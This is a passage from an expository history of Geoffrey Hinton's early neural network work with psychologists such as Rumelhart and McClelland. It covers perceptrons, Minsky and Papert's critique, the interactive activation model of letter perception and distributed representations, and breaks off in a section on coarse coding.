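# Geoffrey Hinton's work with psychologists and neuroscientists and the revival of neural networks

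## Neural networks and psychology before 1978

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-born computer scientist with a degree in experimental psychology who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield for work on artificial neural networks. These are computing systems made of many simple units, loosely resembling nerve cells, that learn from examples instead of following a programmer's rules. Networks with many layers now underlie most of what the public knows as artificial intelligence (AI), from speech recognition to chatbots. Hinton kept working on neural networks in the 1970s, when most AI researchers had given them up. From 1978 he developed them largely with researchers who studied the mind and brain, above all the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland and the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski. Their joint models helped make neural networks scientifically respectable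 again in the 1980s, more than twenty years before the networks were widely used in practice.

Psychology played a part in neural network research well before 1978. Frank Rosenblatt, who built the best-known early network, was a psychologist, as were some supporters of the rival approach.

### Units, weights and layers

A unit is a simplified artificial neuron. It takes in numbers from other units and multiplies each by a weight, the adjustable strength of the connection between the two units. It then adds the products and compares the sum with a threshold. In the all-or-none version that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts introduced in the 1940s, the unit puts out 1 if the sum reaches the threshold and 0 if it does not. For inputs v₁, v₂ and so on, weights w₁, w₂ and so on, and a threshold θ:

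output = 1 if w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … ≥ θ, and 0 otherwise.

A positive weight pushes the receiving unit towards firing, and a negative weight holds it back. If a unit has two inputs, each with a weight of 1, and a threshold of 2, it fires only when both inputs are on. With a threshold of 1, either input is enough. The weights and threshold determine what the unit computes, and training a network means changing them until its answers are correct.

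Units are usually arranged in layers. The input units carry the data, such as the brightness of points in an image, and the output units carry the answer. Any units in between are called hidden units. Training examples specify the correct output for each input but not what the hidden units should do, a problem Hinton worked on for more than a decade.

### Rosenblatt's perceptron

Rosenblatt earned a doctorate in psychology at Cornell University in 1956, then built his network, the perceptron, at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, reports that the machine, the Mark 1, had 400 light-sensitive units, 512 "association" units and eight response units. The wiring from the light sensors to the association units was fixed and mostly random. Only the weights from the association units to the response units could change.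 Each of these weights was a motor-driven variable resistor, so the machine filled a room.

Training starts from small random weights. The trainer shows the machine a pattern and compares each response unit's output with the desired one. If the two agree, nothing changes. If a response unit stayed silent when it should have fired, the procedure raises the weights on its connections from the association units that were active. If the unit fired when it should have stayed silent, the procedure lowers those same weights. In one line:

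change in weight = η × (desired output − actual output) × activity of the sending unit,

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. Weights from silent units stay as they are, because the last factor is zero.

In 1960 Rosenblatt proved that if some set of weights solves a given classification, his perceptron learning procedure will find a solution after a finite number of corrections. The theorem drew many people into the field, but it does not apply to classifications that no set of weights can solve. In the same year Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff, engineers at Stanford, published a similar rule that corrects each weight in proportion to the error, measured before the threshold turns the sum into a yes or a no. Backpropagation, the method that later trained hidden units, also relies on a graded error.

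Some very small problems have no solution, so the theorem does not apply to them. For example, if two inputs, each 0 or 1, feed one output unit directly through weights w₁ and w₂, no choice of weights makes the unit fire exactly when the inputs are the same.

| First input | Second input | Correct output | What the weights must satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 ≥ θ |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | w₂ < θ |
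| 1 | 0 | 0 | w₁ < θ |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | w₁ + w₂ ≥ θ |

Adding the conditions in the top and bottom rows gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ, and adding those in the two middle rows gives w₁ + w₂ < 2θ. No values of w₁, w₂ and θ satisfy both, so the corrections would go on forever.

One hidden unit solves the problem. It has weights of 1 from both inputs and a threshold of 2, so it fires only when both are on. The output unit has weights of −1 from each input, +2 from the hidden unit, and a threshold of 0. Its sums for the four rows are 0, −1, −1 and 0, so it fires in exactly the right cases. But a person chose those numbers. Rosenblatt's rule could not have found the weights leading into the hidden unit, because the training examples don't specify when that unit should be on. The Mark 1's association units were in the same position in the network, and whether they included a useful one depended on their random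 wiring.

Textbooks usually state the problem the other way round, as "exclusive or", where the unit must fire when its inputs differ. In an interview for a history project at the University of Edinburgh (2024), Hinton regretted that choice. He thought that describing the problem in terms of sameness might have led people to build in an operation that compares two patterns. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, have such an operation.

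### What Minsky and Papert proved

Minsky and Papert (1969), two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), made the mathematical case against the perceptron in *Perceptrons*. They studied an abstract version of the machine, which applies many partial tests to a figure, multiplies each result by a weight, adds the products, and answers yes if the total exceeds a threshold. If a partial test could inspect the whole figure, that test alone could compute the answer, and the definition would exclude nothing. So they limited each test to either a fixed number of points or a region of fixed diameter, and asked what weighted sums of such tests could compute.

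One of their results concerns whether a figure is connected, meaning all in one piece. A long figure in two pieces can be drawn so that changing either end alone joins the pieces, but changing both ends leaves two pieces again. The perceptron's total must be below the threshold for the original figure and above it when only one end is changed, so each change must raise the total. No single test covers both ends, so when both are changed, the two increases add up. The total is then even higher, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as connected. No choice of weights classifies all four figures correctly, so training cannot fix the error.

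A second result generalises the table above. To tell whether the number of black points in a figure is even or odd, a perceptron needs at least one test that depends on every point. The table shows the two-point case, where the number is even when both points are the same colour.

These theorems apply to networks with one layer of adjustable weights and limited tests. Minsky and Papert's view that extending such networks to several adjustable layers would prove "sterile" was an opinion, and it had little support. In a 1971 progress report, they wrote that almost nothing was known about what multilayer machines could compute, and that they believed these machines could do little more than a simple perceptron. Much later, Minsky still held that the book's methods pointed to limits on multilayer networks' ability to judge connectedness, but he admitted he had no decent proof.

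The tone of *Perceptrons* added to its effect. Minsky and Papert dismissed most earlier writing on perceptrons as "without scientific value", though they also thought the enthusiasts of the 1950s had been nearer the truth than their solemn critics. Competition for funding mattered too. In the essay *One AI or Many?*, Papert retold the affair as a fairy tale in which two sister sciences compete for money from the Pentagon's research agency, and the book is the weapon meant to kill one of them. Rosenblatt, who might have answered the book, died in a sailing accident in 1971, leaving only sketches of how to train networks with several layers.

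Hinton later complained that readers took the opinion for a theorem. In the Edinburgh interview, he also says he suspects that Minsky and Papert would have counted something as a learning procedure only if it was certain to reach the answer, as Rosenblatt's was where an answer existed. Nobody found such a procedure for deeper networks, but people eventually found one that reaches good answers most of the time.

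### The symbolic approach

The approach that prevailed instead treats thinking as the manipulation of symbols by explicit rules. A symbolic program stores facts as structured expressions, such as "block A is on block B", and applies rules that transform one expression into another until it reaches a solution. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, wrote programs that solved puzzles in this way and compared the programs' steps with what people said while thinking aloud. The approach appealed strongly to psychologists because they could now write a theory of a mental process as a program and run it. In linguistics, Noam Chomsky had argued that children are born with much of the structure of grammar, which fitted well with the idea that the mind works by rules.

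The leading example was Terry Winograd's doctoral work at MIT, a program that held typed conversations about a simulated world of toy blocks. It could follow an instruction to take the block on top of the green one and put it in a box, and many AI researchers took this as proof that it understood. In their *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report*, Minsky and Papert also used a picture puzzle from an intelligence test to argue that there was little point in separating perception from the rest of thought and knowledge.

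### From holograms to Edinburgh

Hinton's interest in the brain began at school. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), he credits this to a cleverer friend, who came in one day talking about holograms and the psychologist Karl Lashley. Lashley had cut out parts of rats' brains to find where a memory is kept, and had concluded that memories are spread over many neurons. A hologram is similar, since each fragment of the plate holds a blurred version of the whole picture. Hinton dates the conversation to about 1965 in the interview and to 1966 elsewhere.

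At Cambridge, Hinton looked for an account of how the brain works and did not find one. He told Tom Mitchell, on the podcast series *Machine Learning*, that the physiology course was supposed to cover the central nervous system but taught only how impulses travel along a nerve fibre. He called philosophy "even less useful" and psychology "completely hopeless", although he graduated in experimental psychology in 1970. He then worked as a carpenter for some months.

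Hinton then worked as a research assistant on a study of how children aged three to five learn to talk, which was designed to test Chomsky's claim that language is largely innate. The children wore small radio microphones at home, and the project gathered about 170,000 utterances. According to Hinton, nobody knew how to analyse them. Hinton thought Chomsky's theory was rubbish, and arrived in Edinburgh in 1972 planning a doctorate that would refute it with a neural network called LUDWIG (Language Understanding Device Without Innate Grammar).

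Edinburgh had the only well-funded AI centre in Britain. Hinton came to work there because of Christopher Longuet-Higgins, an eminent theoretical chemist who had switched to neural networks at about forty and had done respected work on memory. At about the time Hinton arrived, Longuet-Higgins read Winograd's thesis and went over to the symbolic approach. As Hinton's supervisor, he urged him to do the same for most of five years, first in Edinburgh and from 1974 at the University of Sussex. Hinton kept asking for another six months to work on neural networks. Steve Isard, a postdoctoral researcher in the group, took over much of the day-to-day advising. The philosopher Aaron Sloman was one of the few others who took the project seriously.

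### Willshaw's memory and a network that could call itself

Another was David Willshaw, who had worked with Longuet-Higgins on a device that stores pairs of patterns. The device is a grid in which every input line crosses every output line, with a switch at each crossing, all initially off. Storing a pair turns on each switch where an active input line meets an active output line. For example, one pair might link input lines 1 and 2 to outputs a and c, and another might link lines 2 and 3 to outputs b and c. To recall the first pair, lines 1 and 2 are activated, and each output line counts the active inputs that reach it through a switch that is on. Outputs a and c each count two and fire, while b counts one and does not. Both pairs use the switch where line 2 meets c, so neither memory has a place of its own, much as Lashley had supposed.

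The memory makes more errors as the grid fills up. When half the switches are on, each switch between an active input line and an output that should be silent has roughly a one-in-two chance of being on. With ten active input lines, the output fires wrongly only if all ten switches are on, which happens about once in a thousand times. The memory therefore works well until it is quite full, then gets worse gradually. Hinton thinks Willshaw never received due credit, and that the device could easily have passed for an improvement on the better-known network Hopfield published a decade later.

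Hinton also first encountered the hidden-unit problem through Willshaw and a colleague, Peter Buneman. They worked with features that were either present or absent. If two such features occur in all four possible combinations, neither can be inferred with certainty from the other, so a pair shows structure only if at least one combination is missing. When all four occurred, as Hinton remembers it, somebody had to add the missing element by hand. Hinton began to wonder how a network could find that element itself.

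Fellow students objected instead that neural networks could not do recursion, in which a procedure calls itself partway through and then picks up where it left off. Everybody at Edinburgh programmed in languages built around recursion and thought it close to the essence of intelligence. In 1973 Hinton answered with a network that drew capital letters. Its instructions defined an I as a T with an extra stroke across the bottom. To draw an I, the network had to break off, draw a T, and then remember that it had been drawing an I, and the I's size and position.

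For this to be true recursion, the inner task must use the same units and weights as the outer one, so the network has to store the outer task while the units are busy. Hinton thought it biologically absurd to copy the units for every level. The network instead used a short-term associative memory, held in temporary weights, linking groups of units that were active together. One group kept count of the level. To return from the inner task, the network lowered the count by one and set all the other groups to a neutral "don't know" state. The count then retrieved the states associated with it, those states helped to restore one another, and the drawing resumed at its next step.

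The network ran on a machine with 192 kilobytes of memory that about forty researchers shared. Hinton had to specify what every group of units should do at every moment, because there was no way yet to train hidden units. He first gave a research talk on the network in 1973, and recalls that the audience could not see why anyone would use a network for recursion when an ordinary program did it so easily. This account relies on Hinton's memory and a teletype printout found decades later. The work was still unpublished in 2024.

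### The thesis

In his doctoral thesis, *Relaxation and Its Role in Vision* (1977), Hinton asked how a visual system settles on one interpretation when each part of a picture could be several things. As a test case, his program had to find a puppet of up to fifteen parts in a heap of overlapping transparent rectangles. A rectangle might be a thigh, an upper arm or no part of the puppet, depending on its neighbours, which were just as ambiguous.

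The program lists the plausible hypotheses, such as "this rectangle is the trunk" or "these two meet in a knee", and gives each a "supposition value" between 0 and 1. It writes logical relations between hypotheses as inequalities, so "at least one of p and q" becomes s_p + s_q ≥ 1 and "not both" becomes s_p + s_q ≤ 1. A joint can exist only if both its parts do, so its value cannot exceed either part's value. The best puppet has the most joints, so the program maximises the sum of the joints' values within these limits.

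Hinton explained the search geometrically, treating the whole set of values as a single point in a space with one dimension for each hypothesis. Every inequality is a flat wall, and the permitted states form a solid with flat faces. A weak constant force pulls the point towards states with more joints, and if the point crosses a wall, another force pushes it back in proportion to how far it has crossed. At each step all the values change slightly in the direction of the combined force, and this process, called relaxation, repeats until hardly anything changes. Because the solid has no dents and the score rises evenly in one direction, the point cannot get stuck at a state that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Ideally the hypotheses that make up the best puppet end near 1 and the rest near 0.

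The highest-scoring solution does not always accept or reject each hypothesis outright. Suppose three hypotheses are equally attractive and no two can both be true. The correct answer accepts one of them and scores 1, but setting each to one half satisfies all the inequalities and scores 1½. Adding an inequality that limits the sum of the three to 1 fixes this case. An early version of the program sometimes ended with such intermediate values. Given a nonsense picture with two equally good interpretations, even the final version did not settle on either until Hinton gave it a hint. It also handled an upside-down puppet exactly as easily as an upright one, which people do not.

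Hinton conceded that an ordinary search would probably be faster on these pictures, and that the thesis offered no evidence that human vision works by relaxation. He claimed that the method suited hardware in which many simple elements work at once, as in the brain. In the last chapter he applied it to statements about family relationships. The program accepted the statement that a certain person was female, then rejected it when given the statement that this person had a wife. Hinton wrote all the rules for this program by hand, and nine years later he returned to family trees with a network that learned.

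The thesis complicates the story Hinton tells in interviews of being a lone defender of neural networks among unbelievers. It involves no learning, reprints the argument that perceptrons cannot judge connectedness, and refers to "futile efforts like perceptrons". Hinton agreed with Minsky and Papert that a perceptron only sorts a picture into a category, whereas seeing produces a structured description of objects, their parts and how they relate. His disagreement with symbolic AI was narrower. He wanted to use numbers, which most AI researchers distrusted, and to have many small influences act together instead of writing step-by-step searches as they did. The acknowledgements thank Longuet-Higgins for supervising "tirelessly". In the later interviews Hinton describes shouting matches, but also says his supervisor was helpful in the end.

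### The Lighthill report

By then there was little work in Britain for anyone with such a degree. In 1973 the Science Research Council, which paid for most British AI, had published a review of the field by the applied mathematician James Lighthill. Lighthill mainly objected that symbolic AI methods break down on realistic problems because the number of combinations to search grows explosively. As Hinton recalls it, the report made an exception for research on how the brain works. He has since said that Lighthill was basically right.

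The effect on jobs was nevertheless severe. Hinton remembers only one university post in AI in the whole country, but his accounts of who got it differ. In the Edinburgh interview he says it went to Harry Barrow and later to Alan Bundy, and in the conversation with Mitchell he says it went to Bundy. Mark Steedman, a fellow student who worked on music with symbolic methods, had to take a job in psychology. Some research money remained, since the thesis acknowledges a council grant for work on vision, but such grants paid for temporary posts.

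After finishing his thesis, Hinton taught unpaid for a few months at a free school in London, then returned to Sussex as a postdoctoral researcher with Sloman. He received the degree in 1978, according to the University of Toronto's biographical page *Geoffrey Hinton*. With no prospect of a permanent post, he applied for positions in the United States and got a fellowship at the University of California, San Diego, with Donald Norman and David Rumelhart, two psychologists who thought neural networks were worth considering.

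## San Diego, 1978–1981: a network model of how people read letters

The University of California, San Diego, first rejected Hinton's application. He accepted another postdoctoral post, but within two hours San Diego called with an offer and he withdrew from the other job, as he tells it in a profile for the Golden Goose Award. The Sloan Foundation, a private charity, funded the San Diego post. Norman, the senior scientist in the laboratory, had obtained the money to bring together junior researchers from computer science, physics and neuroscience.

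Hinton's *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) lists him as a visiting scholar in San Diego from October 1978 to September 1980. The group he joined included psychologists and linguists. According to UC San Diego, its members went on to found the world's first department of cognitive science.

Rumelhart and McClelland had both lost faith in the symbolic approach before Hinton arrived. Rumelhart was a mathematical psychologist who liked to turn vague ideas into explicit models. He built symbolic models in the early 1970s, found them unsatisfactory, and in 1977 published a paper proposing that readers use every available source of information at once, from letter shapes to sentence meaning. McClelland, who joined the department in 1974, had a background in animal learning and the physiology of the senses. In *From Brain to Machine* (2024), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, he recalls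 experiments that measured how single neurons in a cat's cortex responded to line segments. The responses were continuous and depended on context, and he could not reconcile them with a mind that applies clear rules in discrete steps.

McClelland and Rumelhart discovered over coffee that they were both trying to model how surrounding letters affect the perception of a letter. McClelland was using findings from his time as a graduate student, and Rumelhart was using some of his own. Both had grants from the National Science Foundation, and the US Navy's research office also paid for the work.

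### Why a letter is easier to read inside a word

Psychologists had known since the 1880s that people who glimpse a string of letters report more of them correctly if the letters spell a word. This did not prove that knowing the word changes what people see. They might see only fragments and guess the rest from their knowledge of spelling. Or they might see all the letters equally well either way but forget a random string before reporting it.

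In 1969 the psychologist Gerald Reicher published an experiment that ruled out both explanations. He briefly showed people a word, an unpronounceable string or a single letter, followed by a patterned mask that cut the viewing short, then asked which of two letters had appeared in a given position. After WORK, for example, the choice might be between D and K. Since WORD and WORK are both words, knowing how to spell does not help. People still chose more accurately when the letter had appeared in a word than in a random string, or even on its own. Forgetting cannot explain the advantage over a single letter, since one letter is no harder to remember than four.

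The size of the advantage depends on the display. McClelland and James Johnston found in 1973 that, with a bright display followed by a patterned mask, people chose the correct letter 80% of the time when it was in a word and 65% of the time when it was in a row of number signs. With a dim display followed by a blank field, the scores were 78% and 73%. Mezrich repeated Reicher's conditions at the University of Michigan and found words 6.1% ahead of single letters.

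Two other findings made the effect harder to explain. Letters in pronounceable non-words such as MAVE also had an advantage, although readers have no memory of MAVE. The advantage also did not depend on how far the other letters narrowed the possibilities. Only three letters make a word with _HIP, while nine or more make a word with _INK, so if readers worked out the first letter by elimination, they should do better with _HIP. Johnston found in a careful 1978 test that they did no better with _HIP.

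### The interactive activation model

McClelland and Rumelhart (1981), in *An Interactive Activation Model of Context Effects in Letter Perception*, proposed a network with three levels of units. The bottom level has detectors for the presence or absence of each of 14 line segments in each of four letter positions. The middle level has a unit for every letter in every position, so a K at the end of a word has a different unit from a K at the beginning. The top level has one unit for each of 1,179 common four-letter words. This is a local representation, in which one unit stands for one item.

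Each letter or word unit has an activation, a number between −0.2 and 1 that corresponds roughly to the strength of the evidence for that letter or word. Units that support each other, such as the word "work" and a final K, have excitatory connections, and units that conflict have inhibitory ones. Only units with an activation above zero affect others. The weights depend on the levels they connect and not on the particular letter or word:

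| Connection | Excitation | Inhibition |
|---|---|---|
| Feature to letter | 0.005 | 0.15 |
| Letter to word | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Word to letter | 0.30 | 0 |
| Word to word | none | 0.21 |
| Letter to letter | none | 0 |

The connections from words back to letters make the model "interactive". Evidence travels up from the features and down from the words at the same time, so the network can start identifying the word before it has finished identifying the letters.

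Time advances in small steps, or cycles. On each cycle the program first works out every unit's net input:

net input = sum of (excitatory weight × activation of sender) − sum of (inhibitory weight × activation of sender).

It then scales the net input by the room the unit has left to move. For a unit with activation a,

effect = net input × (1 − a) if the net input is positive, and
effect = net input × (a + 0.2) if it is negative.

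A unit near its maximum therefore rises very little however strong the support, and a unit near its minimum hardly falls. Finally, the activation drifts back towards a resting level r while the effect is added:

new a = a − 0.07 × (a − r) + effect.

The resting level is 0 for letters and between −0.05 and 0 for words. More common words have higher resting levels, so they need less evidence to become active.

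### Reading WORK with part of the K missing

McClelland and Rumelhart traced an example in which a reader picks up every feature of W, O and R but only some features of the last letter. Those features fit only K or R. The unit for a final D, for instance, receives at least one conflicting feature, which subtracts 0.15 from its input. Thirteen matching features would add only 0.065, so D quickly drops out.

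Suppose that, early on, the units for W, O, R, the final K and the final R each have an activation of 0.1. Four of them excite the unit for "work", adding 4 × 0.07 × 0.1 = 0.028, and the final R inhibits it, subtracting 0.004, for a net input of 0.024. "Word" matches three of the active letters and conflicts with both candidates for the last letter, so its net input is 0.021 − 0.008 = 0.013. "Weak" and "wear" each match two and conflict with three, so each gets 0.002.

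By about the fourth cycle, the activation of "work" has risen above zero, and the word starts sending activation back to its letters. When its activation is 0.2, it adds 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.06 to the input of the final K, almost as much as all 14 features would if they matched. It adds nothing to the final R. K therefore becomes more active than R, although the features fit both letters equally well.

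"Word" rises at first, then falls below its resting level as "work" inhibits it. "Weak" and "wear" are equally active for about nine cycles. "Weak" then becomes slightly more active because its K is now more active than the R in "wear". After some forty cycles, "work" and K both have activations close to 0.8. R stays active at a much lower level, since word units can strengthen letters but not suppress them.

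To produce an answer, the model keeps a running average of each letter's activation, in which the current cycle counts for 5%. It converts this average into a response strength, e^(10 × average). The probability of picking a letter is its strength divided by the total for all 26 letters in that position. If K averaged 0.5, R 0.2 and each of the other letters −0.2, the strengths would be about 148 for K, 7 for R and 3 for the other 24 combined, and the model would pick K 93% of the time. In Reicher's task, if the chosen letter is one of the two on offer, the model gives that answer. Otherwise, it picks one of the two at random.

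Because the average lags behind the activations, a letter whose activation stayed constant for 15 cycles would have an average of only about half that level. A patterned mask then brings in conflicting features and wipes out the activations within a few more cycles. Letters in a word are identified more accurately because feedback raises their activations further in the short time available.

### How well the model matched people

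The same mechanism produces the advantage for MAVE. The string initially activates 16 words, including "have", "gave", "save" and "make", most of which share three letters with it. None becomes very active, because the words inhibit one another, but together they send back nearly as much activation as the word "cave" does when a reader sees CAVE. A random string of consonants shares at most two letters with most words and gets almost no feedback from them. The model thus produces an advantage for pronounceable strings without any rules of spelling or pronunciation.

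The model also explains Johnston's result. When the display is clear, the word shown dominates competing words and supplies most of the feedback, so the number of other letters that could have completed the word makes little difference. Ruling out letters matters more when the display is dim and some features are missing.

The table compares the percentage of correct choices in several experiments with the model's results. The last three rows come from the test with consonant strings described below.

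| Letter shown in | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| A word, bright display and patterned mask | 80 | 81 |
| Number signs, same display | 65 | 66 |
| A word, dim display and blank field | 78 | 78 |
| Number signs, same display | 73 | 68 |
| A pronounceable non-word | 78 | 78 |
| No other letters, same experiment | 66 | 67 |
| A word that few letters could complete | 77 | 77 |
| A word that many letters could complete | 79 | 76 |
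| A word-like consonant string (SPCT) | 78 | 79 |
| A pronounceable non-word (SPET) | 78 | 79 |
| An unword-like consonant string (XPQJ) | 62 | 68 |

The model differs most from people in the dim display, where its advantage for words is twice as large as theirs. McClelland and Rumelhart suggested that people sometimes remember the raw visual impression, which would make them rely less on words.

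### Weights set by hand

The close match is less impressive than it looks, because McClelland and Rumelhart chose the weights to produce it. They describe a long search for one set of values that would reproduce all the experiments. They let only the probability of detecting a feature and the timing of the mask vary between experiments. The network did not learn. Rosenblatt's perceptron had adjusted one layer of its own weights, but McClelland and Rumelhart specified every connection themselves and entered the spelling of each word in the network's vocabulary.

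Rumelhart and McClelland (1982) put the model through harder tests in the second part of *An Interactive Activation Model of Context Effects in Letter Perception*. If feedback from words helps people identify letters, then showing the surrounding letters for longer should make the target letter easier to identify. Ten students saw displays in which the other three letters stayed on the screen for between 0.6 and 1.67 times as long as the target. As that time increased, their accuracy rose from below 65% to above 80%, although they did not notice that the letters came on at different times. The model's accuracy, with the weights from the first paper, rose from 66% to 81%. In a second experiment, showing numerals around the target for longer did not help, so the longer display was not simply acting as a warning signal.

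Rumelhart and McClelland had to change the model to fit other results. To reproduce the benefit of showing the rest of a non-word for longer, they revised the weights and added a threshold to the competition between words. The revised model performed about 5% better on non-words made of common letter pairs, although people had shown almost no such difference. Earlier experiments had found that non-words lose their advantage when people do not expect to see any. The model could reproduce this if readers were able to adjust the inhibition from letters to words. To account for a finding about masks made of letters, Rumelhart and McClelland had to increase the strength of the feature connections eightfold, and with those values the model no longer accounted for the timing experiments.

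Rumelhart and McClelland asked whether any evidence could show such an adjustable model to be wrong. They said some results would count against it, such as better performance on random strings than on words, and they looked for a prediction that rival theories would not make. Most of those theories explained the advantage of MAVE by spelling rules, familiar letter groups or the translation of letters into sounds. In the model, the advantage depends on how many words a string resembles, not on pronounceability itself. SPCT is unpronounceable, but it differs by one letter from "spat", "spit" and "spot", so its P should be easier to identify.

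The experiment compared strings like SPCT with pronounceable ones like SPET and with strings like XPQJ, which resemble hardly any words. People identified letters correctly 78% of the time in strings like SPCT and SPET, and 62% of the time in strings like XPQJ. The margin of error on the difference between the first two kinds was nearly plus or minus five percentage points, so pronounceability may still have a small benefit. Even so, this is better evidence for the model than any of the matches in the first paper, because the prediction came before the result and went against what most psychologists would have expected.

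### Massaro's objection

The psychologist Dominic Massaro made the most serious criticism in 1989. He was criticizing TRACE, a speech perception model that McClelland and Jeffrey Elman had built on the same principles, but his argument also applied to the letter model. It concerned how people combine what they hear or see with what they expect from the context.

In Massaro's experiment, people heard one of five sounds, ranging from a clear L to a clear R, and said which of the two it was. The sound came after S, P or T. English has words beginning with SL but not SR, and with TR but not TL, so S favours L and T favours R, while P allows both. According to the older theories of perception, context and sound make independent contributions, which multiply:

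odds of answering R = (odds from the sound) × (odds from the context).

In many experiments, context multiplied the odds of hearing one sound rather than another by the same factor, whichever the sound itself favoured. For example, a context that favours R over L by 3 to 1 raises the odds of R from 2 to 1 to 6 to 1, or from 1 to 4 to 3 to 4. TRACE did not reproduce this pattern. Massaro's critique raised the possibility that the cause was the two-way flow of activation, which would mean that the model's central idea was wrong. In an interactive network, the ambiguous sound helps to activate the word units that carry the influence of the context, so the contributions of sound and context need not stay separate.

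McClelland (1991) replied in *Stochastic Interactive Processes and the Effect of Context on Perception*, accepting the failure but attributing it to the way the models produced responses. In both models, activation followed a fixed course, and chance entered only at the end, when the formula turned activations into response probabilities. When McClelland instead added randomness to the input or to the units themselves, the simulations showed the independent pattern, with activation still flowing both ways. The simulations worked only under certain conditions, but McClelland proved the result under much more general conditions for a version based on the Boltzmann machine, a network of randomly firing units that Hinton and Sejnowski had developed in the meantime.

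The reply preserved the idea of two-way processing but not the original model, and McClelland acknowledged in a later review that Massaro had been right about that model. The reply also made the two theories harder to tell apart. If an interactive network and a simple multiplication of odds predict the same final choices, researchers need evidence about how processing unfolds over time, and the older theories made no predictions about that.

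### The 1979 workshop and its book

McClelland and Rumelhart acknowledged a debt to Hinton's thesis. They described their network as a relaxation system that settles on the best interpretation of a word, much as his program had settled on a puppet. They also drew on Stephen Grossberg's equations for neural activity and noted similarities with the associative memories of James Anderson, at Brown University, and Teuvo Kohonen, in Finland. These researchers had mostly worked separately.

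In 1979 Hinton and Anderson organised a workshop in San Diego. Rumelhart, McClelland and Kohonen took part, as did Sejnowski, who says in a conversation published by AIhub that it was his first neural network workshop and that he met Hinton there. He recalls that the field had no organisation at the time and describes those present as "a bunch of isolated researchers working on our own".

Hinton and Anderson edited the papers as *Parallel Models of Associative Memory* (1981). In the opening chapter, Anderson and Hinton contrast human memory with that of an ordinary computer, which finds an item by its address, a number giving its location. It is difficult for such a computer to find an item from an arbitrary part of its contents, but people do something similar whenever a partial description reminds them of a person or thing. A network can do this without addresses, because the active units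 that represent the known part excite the units for the rest through their connections. Willshaw's grid of switches had worked in this way. They also argue that a central processor handling one instruction after another cannot use a large body of knowledge all at once, whereas a network's knowledge is in its connections and takes effect as soon as the units become active.

The contributors disagreed about what a single unit should stand for. Jerome Feldman and Scott Fahlman, both computer scientists, proposed units that each stood for a particular item, with connections between them replacing addresses. Others in the book, including Anderson and Hinton, preferred to represent an item as a pattern of activity over many units, each of which responds to many items. The letter model, like Feldman and Fahlman's proposals, used a single unit for each item, with one for "work" and another for "word",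 and Hinton urged Rumelhart and McClelland to abandon this approach. Stanford HAI dates his arrival and this advice to the early 1980s, but his curriculum vitae and UC San Diego's own account put him there from 1978, three years before the model appeared in print.

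## Distributed representations and mental imagery, 1979–1986

Hinton's alternative, a pattern of activity over shared units, is called distributed representation. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986), a chapter based on a technical report by Hinton, gave the fullest account. McClelland and Rumelhart had already published a model of the same kind in *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information* (1985), which replaced single-item units with patterns.

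In the 1986 chapter, Hinton and his co-authors presented distributed representations as one way of using neuron-like units to implement the rules and concept networks that AI researchers used, with some useful additional abilities. They thought it wrong to treat the idea as a rival to the symbolic approach.

### Eight units and four animals

Suppose eight units represent animals, and each animal is a pattern of four active units. Units 1 and 2 are on for every ape, and units 3 and 4 are on for every bird. Units 5 to 8 distinguish one ape, or one bird, from another. A ninth unit represents liking onions, an example from the chapter. Its activity is the sum of the weights from the active units, and all the weights start at 0.

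The network first learns that chimpanzees like onions. The sum for chimpanzees is 0 and should be 1, so under the Widrow–Hoff rule with a step size of 0.25, the four active weights each rise by 0.25. Then the network learns that gibbons do not like onions. Their sum is 0.5 and should be 0, so their four weights each fall by 0.125.

| Animal | Active units | Sum after the chimpanzee lesson | Sum after the gibbon lesson |
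|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Gorilla | 1, 2, 5, 7 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Gibbon | 1, 2, 7, 8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sparrow | 3, 4, 5, 8 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

Without any training on gorillas, the network predicts that they like onions because they share three units with chimpanzees. The prediction weakens after the network learns that gibbons don't like onions, and people would probably revise their guesses in much the same way. Because the animals share units, the gibbon training also weakens what the network learned about chimpanzees. Repeated training on both facts brings the value for chimpanzees back to 1 and leaves the value for gorillas at 0.5.

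If unit 1 fails after the first lesson, the sum for each ape drops by 0.25, and chimpanzees still have the highest sum. With a local representation, learning about chimpanzees would have changed one weight and left gorillas at 0. Losing the chimpanzee unit would have erased everything the network had learned about chimpanzees and nothing else.

Eight units can represent only eight animals if each unit stands for one animal, but they can form 70 different patterns with four units active. The network cannot give all 70 patterns unrelated properties, though, because similar patterns have similar effects. Much therefore depends on the choice of patterns, which a person made here. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) had a network find the patterns.

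### Making room for a new concept

In a local scheme, a new concept needs a spare unit that already has connections to the right places. Hinton and colleagues calculated that in a collection of a million units, each connected at random to 10,000 others, the chance that even one unit is connected to a particular set of six is one in a million. A distributed network needs no spare unit, since small changes to many existing weights can make a new pattern stable. It can also split one concept gradually into two, whereas a local scheme requires a decision at some moment that a new concept exists.

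This account draws no sharp line between remembering and guessing. As in Willshaw's grid, the same connections store many memories, so the network may settle into a pattern that it never stored but that fits the rest of what it has learned. Nothing in the pattern itself shows that it is false. Hinton and colleagues saw this as a point in the theory's favour, because people also fill gaps in their memories with plausible inventions.

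### Coarse coding

The chapter calculates how precisely a group of units can represent something, such as the position of a dot on a square sheet. If each cell of a 100-by-100 grid has its own unit, for 10,000 units in all, a dot moving from one side to the other activates 100 units in turn, so the code distinguishes 100 positions along the line. Doubling the accuracy takes four times as many units. With k dimensions, accuracy grows only as the kth root of the number of units.

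Suppose instead that each unit responds to a large circular zone, its receptive field, and that the circles lie scattered at random and overlap. The set of active units changes whenever the dot crosses the edge of a circle. A straight path cuts every circle whose centre lies within one radius of it, and crosses the edge of each twice. Those centres fill a strip along the path, whose width is proportional to the radius r. With n units,

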